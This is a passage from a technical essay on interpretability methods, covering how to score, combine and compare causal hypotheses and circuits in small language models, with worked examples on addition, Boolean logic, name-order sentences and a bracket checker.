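2. For each hypothesis, the algorithm ranks the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph. It goes down the list and adds each input that keeps the group's IIA at or above the minimum.
3. The hypothesis with the largest group receives those inputs, and the algorithm repeats step 2 with the rest.
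4. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial hypothesis that the layer holds the complete sum, which is always accurate but says nothing about the order of addition.

The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial hypothesis. In a small example with eight inputs and a minimum IIA of 40%, one hypothesis has an IIA of 8/28, or 29%, over all the inputs. The algorithm finds five inputs on which its IIA is 45%. A second hypothesis has no successful swaps among the other three, so the algorithm assigns them to the trivial hypothesis, and the strength is 5/8, or about 62%.

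A higher minimum makes the hypothesis more faithful but usually weaker. At 100%, every group has to be a clique, as in the older method. At 0%, any single hypothesis could cover all the inputs.

At layer 7, combining hypotheses helped when the minimum was between 90% and 100%. Combining X + Y with either X or Y covered more inputs than any of the three alone, and so did combining Z with Y + Z or with X + Z. Using all the hypotheses together covered the most. At a minimum of 80%, single hypotheses did as well as combinations.

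These combinations could all come from one method of addition. If layer 7 holds X for some inputs and X + Y for others, the network may have completed more steps of that method on some inputs than on others. Hypotheses that divide the inputs at one layer could therefore all be correct about a single algorithm. Repeating the analysis at layers 6 and 8 would help, because if so, the inputs for which layer 7 holds only X should reach X + Y at a later layer.

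The scoring also makes combinations look better than they are, because it counts only swaps within a group. If a combined hypothesis splits the inputs into two equal halves, about half of all possible swaps have their base in one group and their source in the other, and these are left out of the score. A single hypothesis that covers all the inputs has to predict these swaps correctly too.

### Perfect scores on Boolean logic

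Pîslar and colleagues report exact shares for a second task, in which another version of GPT-2 small evaluates expressions such as NOT(NOT X AND Y). Each expression may have a negation before X, before Y and before the bracket. The operator is AND or OR, and X and Y are each true or false. These six binary choices give 2⁶ = 64 inputs.

The network could work from the inside out. It could also apply the outer negation first, using De Morgan's laws, which turn NOT(X AND Y) into (NOT X) OR (NOT Y). The researchers tested hypotheses about intermediate values in both methods. At layer 10, with a minimum IIA of 100%, they found the following:

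| Hypotheses about what layer 10 holds | Inputs explained perfectly |
|---|---|
| Any one of the hypotheses below, alone | 50% or less |
| X after its own negation, combined with either X itself or the negation sign in front of X | 75% |
| The negation sign in front of X, combined with X after both its own and the outer negation | 88% |

In the last row, each hypothesis alone covers less than 50%, so each must contribute at least 38 points to the total. This looks like a clear case of two hypotheses covering different inputs.

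But perfect groups are easy to find on this task, even if swaps at the chosen locations have no effect on the network. In that case, the hypothesis about X after its own negation would still be right for every base whose answer does not depend on that value, such as "X AND false" or "X OR true". These bases make up 32 of the 64 inputs and form a perfect group. Among the other 32, the hypothesis about the negation sign would be right whenever base and source have the same sign, which yields a second perfect group of 16. Together the two hypotheses would explain 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

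The reported figures of 50% and 75% are therefore no better than inert locations would produce. The 88% is better than the 75% that the same calculation gives for that combination. There is separate evidence that the locations carry information, since the single hypotheses all had an IIA of at least 80% over all pairs of inputs, whereas inert locations would have about 75%. Geiger, Lu and colleagues require a group to include a swap that should change the answer, which would have excluded both of the groups in this calculation.

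Inert locations are less of a problem for the sums, which have 28 possible answers instead of two. The largest perfect group for X + Y at such a location would be the 100 inputs in which X and Y add up to 11, or 10% of the total.

### Groups chosen after seeing the scores

A more general problem arises when researchers choose groups using the scores that the groups are supposed to explain. Suppose each hypothesis succeeds on a random half of the inputs, for no systematic reason. If a researcher assigns inputs to whichever hypothesis worked on them, two hypotheses cover 75% of the inputs and seven cover 99%. But the researcher would not know which hypothesis to use on a new input, and any choice would be right only half of the time.

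Pîslar and colleagues build and score each partition on all the inputs, so their results do not rule out this kind of luck. They also fit the locations with many of the same kinds of swaps. For the Boolean task they used 4,096 training examples, which equals the number of ordered pairs of the 64 inputs. The partition fairly describes where each hypothesis worked, but it is weaker evidence that the network treats the groups differently.

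One remedy is to hold some inputs back. A researcher could use 500 of the 1,000 sums to form the groups, look for a rule that describes the groups, and use that rule to assign the other 500. The rule is needed because a list of the inputs in each group gives no way to assign an unseen input. Holding back swaps instead of inputs is a weaker check, because it tests whether an input's assignment stays the same when the input is swapped with new partners, but not whether the groups extend to new inputs.

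A rule stated in advance is better still, because the researcher then has no opportunity to fit the groups to the scores. Suppose the rule separates inputs into groups 1 and 2, and the hypotheses score as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 90% | 50% |
| H2 | 60% | 80% |

H1 leads by 30 points in group 1 and trails by 30 in group 2, as we would expect if there were a division of labour. If H1 led by 30 points in both groups, it would be the better hypothesis overall. If both hypotheses dropped by the same amount in group 2, that group would just be harder.

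### Name order in the Mary-and-John task

In the Mary-and-John task, the order of the names is an obvious rule of this kind. Researchers call the two patterns ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA, and the same sentence opening with "When John and Mary" is BABA.

Chen and colleagues used this split to test whether their three-edge chain is indispensable. When they barred their search from using the chain, they found no highly accurate circuit for the full task, so the chain seems indispensable there. But with the same restriction, they found one working circuit for ABBA sentences alone and another for BABA sentences alone. Each uses less than 3.5% of the network's edges, or fewer than about 1,140. They conclude that the chain looks essential only when researchers treat the two patterns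 as one task.

The result shows that a component can be necessary for a mixed set of inputs without being necessary for either part of it. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small solves the two patterns with two separate circuits, because each half is an easier task than the whole. A circuit can always copy the first name if every sentence is ABBA, or the second if every sentence is BABA, without detecting that "John" occurs twice. The chain may be needed only for telling the two patterns apart.

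Chen and colleagues' comparison scores each circuit only on its own pattern. Running it on the other one would help to show what it does:

| What the ABBA circuit does | Accuracy on ABBA | Accuracy on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first name | High | Near 0% |
| Detects the repeated name | High | High |
| Carries information only on ABBA sentences | High | About 50% |

All parts of the intact network run on every sentence, so a circuit that always copies the first name would push towards the wrong answer on BABA sentences. Something else would have to suppress or outweigh it. A hypothesis that assigns inputs to different circuits is therefore incomplete without an account of how the network selects between them.

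Evidence from the intact network suggests that GPT-2 small does treat the two orders differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method works backwards from the parts that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it finds the outputs of earlier parts that made the head attend where it did. It needs only one ordinary run of the network and no ablation. Because it traces the full model's own computation, a circuit can't succeed by using a shortcut that the model doesn't.

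They traced prompts with both name orders and 15 different wordings, then grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits from GPT-2 small fell into two clean clusters, one for each name order (ABBA and BABA), and wording made no clear difference. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". So a rule that divides the inputs correctly for one model may be wrong for another.

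The two clusters in GPT-2 small use many of the same parts. Name-mover head 9.9 works in both, but very different signals direct its attention. In BABA sentences, four earlier heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. In ABBA sentences, the right name comes first, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

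Two hypotheses about these signals could involve the same head and each be right for one name order. Ablating head 9.9 would not distinguish them, because the head matters in both groups. The researcher would have to test what information reaches the head in each group.

### Scoring every circuit on every group

Other researchers have taken differences between circuits as evidence that a network handles groups of inputs differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 examples of one task in several templates. The critical circuits for different templates overlapped little, and the paper concludes that different templates trigger different circuits. It also suggests that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

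Makou and colleagues show why overlap is not enough for this conclusion. In their copying task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model should continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits for different bands looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger.

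When Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on every band, the specialisation disappeared. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits helped on the other bands too. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which suggests that the network represents rare and common tokens in interchangeable ways. They call this mismatch phantom specialization, and attribute it to the search having to choose among redundant edges, a choice that small differences between the inputs can tip.

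A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components, and the tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. The tests also did not cover specialisation within a component or at particular token positions.

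Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used the same kind of cross-scoring and did find differences. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each variant they found a circuit with 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling noise. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants, across three models:

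| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is much more common and harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two numbers failed on three.

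Overlap would have predicted these results poorly. The median intersection over union (IoU) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

Good scores in every group do not prove that there is only one mechanism, either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as that of the circuits found for each task separately. Those circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the one for addition and 55% only to the one for boxes, so the search had mostly joined two circuits into one. A hypothesis that covers all the inputs may be a similar union,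 and a rival that covers only some of them may describe one of its parts more accurately.

Rai and colleagues also tried to group examples without a rule. They estimated how much each edge mattered for each example and clustered examples with similar patterns. They then found a circuit for each cluster and scored it on held-out examples. For comparison, they did the same with random groups.

In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern of this kind. Random groups produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. Splitting the data therefore creates some apparent specialisation, and a random split into groups of the same sizes shows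 how much to expect.

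## What average scores hide

Scoring hypotheses on separate groups of inputs can show that each explains the network's behaviour on different inputs, which their average scores hide. An average can also hide that a hypothesis is false. Causal scrubbing compares the network's average loss before and after swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. If those swaps improve the network's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others, the changes can cancel out and give a false hypothesis a perfect score.

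### Two false hypotheses with perfect averages

Suppose a network should compute the XOR of two bits, outputting 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, but instead always outputs the first bit. The hypothesis is that it always outputs the second bit. If that were true, replacing any input with another that has the same second bit, such as 00 with 10, would not change the output.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Error | Output after a swap | Average error after swaps |
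|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

The error averages 0.5 before and after the swaps, so the hypothesis seems to recover 100% of the loss even though it names the wrong bit. The average hides this failure because the error rose by 0.5 on two inputs and fell by 0.5 on two others. The 100% means only that the average loss did not change. The formula for loss recovered actually gives 0/0 here, because this network does no better than guessing, so shuffling the right answers also gives an average error of 0.5.

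The same thing can happen to a network that does much better than chance. Suppose a network should add three digits and a fourth number, which is either 1 or −1. It adds them correctly but then adds another 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the fourth number has no effect on the output, which means that scrubbing may replace it at random. If the three digits are 4, 9 and 6, there are four equally likely cases:

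| Fourth number | Replacement | Right answer | Output after the swap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffling the right answers gives an average error of about 6, so loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. Splitting the inputs by their fourth number reveals the problem. The average error falls from 2 to 1 when that number is 1 and rises from 2 to 3 when it is −1. Squaring the errors helps only a little. The mean squared error rises from 4 to 6, but loss recovered only drops to about 96%, which most people would still read as strong support.

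The cancellation happens only because both networks make mistakes. Loss can't fall below zero, so if a network is almost perfect, swaps can hardly improve any of its answers, which leaves little to offset the damage they do.

Chan and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the swaps supply the right answers. A model must either guess a bit it cannot work out or output "I don't know", which scores 0. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model follows the best strategy, guessing in easy mode for an average of 0.5 and outputting "I don't know" in hard mode, so its overall average is 0.25.

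The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the right answer in hard mode. Scrubbing may replace a hard input whose right answer is 1 with an easy input on which the model guesses 1. Half of the replacements for hard inputs come from easy mode, and each earns 10 points, so the hard-mode average rises from 0 to 5. The easy-mode average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points, more than ten times the original model's average. A score well above 100% of the original is a reason to look for a fault in the hypothesis.

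### Neglected inhibition

Effects can also cancel between parts of the network instead of between inputs. In another example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that includes only the induction head appears to explain everything.

Average scores can rank the less complete of two rival hypotheses higher. If one hypothesis names only the induction head and the other also names the inhibitory head, the first predicts a logit of 10 and scores 100%, while the second predicts 7 and scores 70%, even though the second describes more of the network correctly.

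Looking at individual inputs would help if the contributions varied between inputs, but not if they were +10, −3 and +3 on every one. For example, the inhibitory head might subtract 6 on half of the inputs and nothing on the rest, while the other parts add nothing on the first half and 6 on the second. The full network's logit would then be 4 on the first half and 16 on the second, while the hypothesis would predict 10 on every input.

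Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation to be common, since it takes some bad luck, but they warn that it could arise if a researcher keeps adding helpful parts to a hypothesis until its score matches the network's. They think it is unlikely when the score is the loss on the network's training data, because training should remove parts that only do harm on that data. This argument is weaker for tasks like the Mary-and-John sentences, because they are a narrow selection of text and GPT-2 small has heads that work against the right name on them.

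The proposed remedy is to let a critic add details to the hypothesis. If adding a true detail changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In this example, a critic who added the inhibitory head would move the predicted logit from 10 to 7. With two rival hypotheses, the obvious details to try adding to each are the parts that only the other includes.

### The bracket checker, class by class

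Redwood Research's bracket checker, a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets balances, has a loss of only 0.0003, so improvements on some inputs can't hide worse results on others. Breaking its scores down by class still shows much more than the average does.

The starting hypothesis was that two heads check whether the sequence has as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. In the first refinement, the two counting heads also check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket. This raised the loss recovered from 88% to 93%. For comparison, the table also includes a model that ignores the sequence and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced sequences in the data.

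| | Loss on balanced sequences | Loss on unbalanced sequences | Loss on all | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess of 26% | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 87% |
| Counting heads compare totals | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 88% |
| Counting heads also check the first bracket | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 93% |

About three quarters of the improvement comes from the balanced sequences, although they make up a quarter of the data. The refinement predicts a gain there. Under the first version, scrubbing a balanced sequence could replace the counting heads' activations with those from a sequence such as ")(()", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing one. The real heads treat that sequence as unbalanced, so the swap pushes the network towards the wrong answer. The refined version forbids this swap. It also permits some new swaps on unbalanced sequences, and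 Chan and colleagues could not tell beforehand whether these would do harm. The loss on unbalanced sequences fell slightly, so the new swaps apparently did no harm.

The 88% looks much less impressive next to a constant guess that ignores the brackets, because the scrubbed network's loss was only slightly lower in both classes. The hypothesis still has some value, since the scrubbed network classified 88% of sequences correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The network's loss was high because it assigned very high probability to its wrong answers. The 93% for the refined version is a clearer success, with about half the constant guess's loss in the balanced class.

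Chan and colleagues note that the 88% score alone did not show that the hypothesis needed refining. Equal totals and a correct first bracket usually occur together in balanced sequences, so much of the score for a claim about one feature is due to the other. If two rival hypotheses name closely related features, their average scores will probably be close too, so the inputs to examine are those on which the features differ.

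### The case for averages, and the alternatives

Chan and colleagues chose the average loss deliberately. The behaviour they want to explain is often itself an average, such as a low loss over a whole dataset. Matching the network on every output would also require them to explain its noise. Even a randomly initialised network gives an output for every input, though no interesting mechanism produced it. Matching every output also would not prove that the claims about the network's interior are right.

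This defence is partly right. The fourth number is irrelevant to why the adding network's average error is 2, since randomising that number leaves the average unchanged. The hypothesis is false only as an account of how the network computes its sums. However, people usually want to know how a network computes something so they can predict what it will do on other inputs. If every input ended in −1, for example, someone who ignored the fourth number would predict an average error of 3, when the real one is 2.

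Apparent noise can matter for the same reason. An answer memorised in training may help on as many test inputs as it hurts on, then cause serious errors on a new kind of input. An explanation that treats it as noise scores no worse on average over the test set, but doesn't predict those errors.

There are several alternatives to comparing averages. One can take the absolute change in loss on each run before averaging, so that gains and losses no longer cancel:

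mean absolute change = average of |loss after the swap − loss before the swap|

One can also compare the outputs directly, without using the right answers, or look for the input on which the hypothesis does worst. In the last column of this table, the contributions to the logit are the same on every input:

| Measure | XOR | Sum with an extra 2 | Neglected inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
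| Mean absolute change | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean distance between outputs | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest increase in error | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each of the last three measures detects both false hypotheses about outputs, but none detects neglected inhibition. Finding a mechanism whose effects cancel within every input takes a further intervention, such as the critic's, because changing the summary statistic can't reveal it.

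Comparing outputs is stricter than comparing losses. If the right answer is 20 and the network's output moves from 22 to 18, the error is 2 both times, although the output has changed by 4. For a language model, the difference between outputs is usually measured with KL divergence, which also counts changes irrelevant to the task.

The absolute measures have the opposite weakness to the average, because noise adds up instead of cancelling. If unexplained noise moves a logit up or down by 1 at random, a true hypothesis that ignores the noise has an average change of 0 but a mean absolute change of 1. This makes it hard to set a pass mark. Comparing two rivals is easier, as long as both leave the same noise unexplained.

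The worst score depends heavily on the number of inputs tested. If a hypothesis fails badly on 1% of inputs, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 500 will almost certainly include at least one. A single badly formed sentence can also determine the worst score. A low percentile, such as the score that 95% of inputs exceed, is more stable and still shows whether a hypothesis fails on a substantial minority of inputs.

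The most useful scores for comparing two rival hypotheses are probably the average change, which shows which way the errors lean, and the mean absolute change, which shows how much has cancelled. If two hypotheses both have an average change near zero but mean absolute changes of 0.1 and 1, the first is much better.

### How ablation and division change the score

A faithfulness score depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same one. They then varied the method for testing Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87% in the original test. That test kept whole heads at particular token positions and replaced everything else with averages.

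Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised the scores substantially. Cutting edges at specific token positions gave a median well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find worrying because this version best matches the original hypothesis. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered them. Computing the averages from more sentences raised the scores.

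There is often no single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so it tests only how the network picks the name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that determine that a name should come next.

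Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with its value on another input changes nothing, so the edge is not part of the circuit under resampling. It is part of the circuit under zero ablation, because setting its value to zero removes the positions. Three automated searches had seemed to make mistakes on this network because they used or approximated resampling but were judged against a reference circuit for zero ablation. All three were perfect when judged against a reference circuit for resampling.

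Two circuits that differ by this edge could therefore both be right, each for its own version of the task. If the choice of ablation changes which of two rivals scores higher, it would be better to report the reversal than to hide it by averaging the scores.

The order of averaging and dividing matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided. One can also divide for each sentence and then average the percentages, and Miller and colleagues found that this gives much higher scores. Here is a simple case with two sentences:

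| | Full network | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 288% |

The second sentence dominates the last row because the full network scores the right name only slightly above the wrong one in that sentence. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommend reporting both the average and the worst case.

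*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that extreme scores mostly reflect how the ratio is defined rather than faults in the circuit. The worst scores tend to occur where the full network's effect is small. In the table, the circuit misses by 1.0 on the first sentence and only 0.4 on the second, yet the second has a far worse ratio. This explains the outliers convincingly, but it is less convincing for the wide spread among ordinary sentences, since GPT-2 small usually has a large logit difference on this task.

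Strange ratios can have causes other than small denominators. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. As the threshold for including parts fell, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and with reversals. Missing inhibitory parts would produce such reversals, because the score would rise when the circuit gained a helpful part and fall when it gained an opposing one. Two circuits compared at one size could therefore rank differently at the next.

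Comparing logit differences directly avoids much of this trouble when the rival circuits are tested on the same network. Both faithfulness scores have the same denominator, so dividing by it adds instability but no information about which circuit is closer to the network.

### Sampling error

Even with a fixed method, a score is an estimate from a sample of inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that circuits are estimates too. A search uses the sample to estimate each part's average importance across all possible inputs, then selects parts according to those estimates. The resulting circuit depends on the sample and the selection rule as well as the network, but researchers seldom report how uncertain it is.

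When two hypotheses have scores for the same inputs, the best comparison is paired. For each input, one subtracts the second hypothesis's score from the first's, then calculates an interval for the average of these differences:

95% interval ≈ average difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

Here n is the number of inputs. Suppose two circuits preserve average logit differences of 3.1 and 2.9 on 200 sentences. Each circuit's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, because sentences that are easy for one circuit are usually easy for the other. If one treated the two sets as unrelated samples, the interval for the lead of 0.2 would run from about −0.09 to 0.49. The paired interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.29, so the lead is clear. (For scores that can only be right or wrong, the two-by-two table contains the same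 information.)

For the bracket checker, Chan and colleagues report losses of 0.52 and 0.30, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03, each from 2,000 scrubbed inputs. The improvement of 0.22 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two losses are treated as independent, its standard error is 0.05, which gives an interval from 0.12 to 0.32. In terms of loss recovered, the gain is 5 points, with an interval from about 3 to 7.

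The small improvement of 0.07 on the roughly 1,480 unbalanced sequences is less certain. If their losses varied as much as losses in the full sample, the improvement would have a standard error of about 0.06 and could easily be chance. But losses within one class may well vary less, and using the same reference sequences for both hypotheses would probably make the comparison more precise.

The n in the formula should count independent inputs. A thousand inputs give almost a million ordered pairs for interchange interventions, but one odd input affects nearly two thousand of those pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would make the interval far too narrow. A simple solution is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of inputs from the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If the inputs come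 from 15 sentence templates and the conclusion is meant to cover other wordings, one should resample whole templates, because the data contain only 15 independent examples of wording.

An interval for two finished circuits leaves out the uncertainty from the search that found them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures this uncertainty by drawing four samples of 1,000 inputs from a set of about 10,000, finding a circuit from each, and calculating the IoU for every pair. It also introduces a modified version of the gradient-based search EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps, but EAP-IG weights every step equally, while the new method weights each step by how far the activation moved. The new method's circuits overlapped at least as much between samples, and often more, with similar faithfulness. So some disagreement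 between rival circuits comes from the estimation method, and a better method would reduce it.

### The cost of many subgroups

Breaking scores down by group reveals cancellation, but each extra group makes the results less certain. Splitting 1,000 inputs into 20 equal groups leaves 50 in each and makes the confidence intervals about 4.5 times as wide. False alarms also become more likely. If two hypotheses are equally good in every group and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk at 5% by allowing each test only 0.25%, which widens the intervals by another 54%, to about seven times the width of the interval for the full sample.

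A claim that H1 specialises in one subgroup needs a test of whether its lead there differs from its lead elsewhere. Suppose H1 leads by 0.3 in one group and by 0.1 in another, each with a standard error of 0.1. Only the first lead is statistically significant, but the leads differ by 0.2 with a standard error of 0.14, so there is no good evidence that the groups differ.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a famous warning about multiple tests. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

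Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 film reviews and found several patterns in its activations that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on those activations also did better than chance on reviews it had not seen.

They recommend repeating an analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and believing a result only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. When they applied this test to such classifiers, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The test needs some care with circuits because a random network has almost no logit difference on the Mary-and-John task. Computing faithfulness would again mean dividing by nearly zero, so we would have to compare the undivided scores.

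Méloux and colleagues consider this a very low bar, because many interpretability questions have more than one correct answer, as when either of two pathways is enough for a task. They suggest reporting a confidence set, which contains every explanation the data don't rule out, instead of a single best one. More inputs remove explanations that were in the set only because of sampling error, but both pathways stay in it however large the sample becomes. To tell two such hypotheses apart, researchers need an experiment where the hypotheses predict different results.

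## Testing whether two causal claims contradict each other

Two causal hypotheses contradict each other if they predict different results for the same intervention on the same part of the network. At least one of them must then be false. Two hypotheses can contradict each other even when both have good average scores, as the two about the S-inhibition heads did.

### Apparent contradictions

Many pairs of claims that seem to contradict each other can both be true. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. One hypothesis is that part P holds X + Y, and another is that part Q does. Both are right if the network keeps a copy in each part and later layers use the average of the two, but each may still fail when tested separately. If X + Y is 3 and Z is 3 in the base input, replacing the value at P alone with 9 raises the average to 6, so the network outputs 9 instead of the predicted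 12. Replacing the value at Q alone has the same effect, while replacing both gives 12.

Two claims can also describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. If one hypothesis is that a part holds X and Y, and another is that it holds X + Y, both predict 12 when the whole part is swapped. They conflict only if the second means that the part holds nothing but the sum. Under that reading, swapping in different values of X and Y with the same sum should leave everything the part influences unchanged.

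Hypotheses limited to different inputs can't contradict each other either, which is why Pîslar and colleagues could combine several in one causal model.

### Choosing a swap that separates the rivals

The earlier swap from 4 + 5 + 9 into 1 + 2 + 3 distinguishes two rival hypotheses about a part of the adding network. The answer should be 12 if the part holds X + Y and 15 if it holds Y + Z. However, other hypotheses make the same predictions. For example, if the part holds only Z, the answer should be 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12.

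A better source is 2 + 4 + 7. Its numbers differ from those of the base by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these differences has a different total, so every hypothesis predicts a different answer:

| What the part holds | Answer after a swap from 4 + 5 + 9 | Answer after a swap from 2 + 4 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| X | 9 | 7 |
| Y | 9 | 8 |
| X + Y | 12 | 9 |
| Z | 12 | 10 |
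| X + Z | 15 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 13 |

An experimenter can run many such swaps and count how often the answer matches each hypothesis and how often it matches none. The last count is important because the better of two rivals may still be wrong. If 40% of answers match X + Y, 10% match Y + Z and 50% match nothing in the table, the first hypothesis matches more answers than the second but explains less than half of the results.

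### Rivals that pass in different subspaces

This test requires both hypotheses to be about the same part of the network, but common methods often assign each its own part. Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace (a set of directions in the network's activations) that fits a hypothesis. It rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the hypothesis's predictions as closely as possible. They searched separately for each hypothesis, using up to 256 of the 4,608 dimensions (six tokens with 768 activations each), so two rival hypotheses can easily end up in different subspaces.

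Both can then be perfectly accurate. If a layer still holds X, Y and Z in separate directions, the search can match X + Y to the directions for X and Y, and Y + Z to the directions for Y and Z. Swaps from 4 + 5 + 9 then give 12 and 15, as predicted, even though the network hasn't added anything yet. Something similar explains why the complete-sum hypothesis passed at every layer of the real model, including the early ones that still hold the numbers separately.

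A network could also compute both sums in different subspaces and get its answer from (X + Y) + (Y + Z) − Y. Swapping only the first sum gives 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, and swapping only the second gives 3 + 14 − 2 = 15. Both hypotheses again pass every test.

Swapping both subspaces together distinguishes the two networks. In the network that keeps the numbers separate, the swap replaces all three, and the answer is 18. In the network that has computed both sums, the answer is 9 + 14 − 2 = 21.

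*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under matching interventions doesn't generally show where the network represents each variable. An experimenter can test two rival hypotheses against each other by fitting a subspace to one and scoring both on swaps of that subspace. Repeating the test with a subspace fitted to the other hypothesis shows whether the two are about the same thing.

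### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

An alignment maps a network's activations to a hypothesis's variables. Rotations are a restricted kind of alignment, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without the restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

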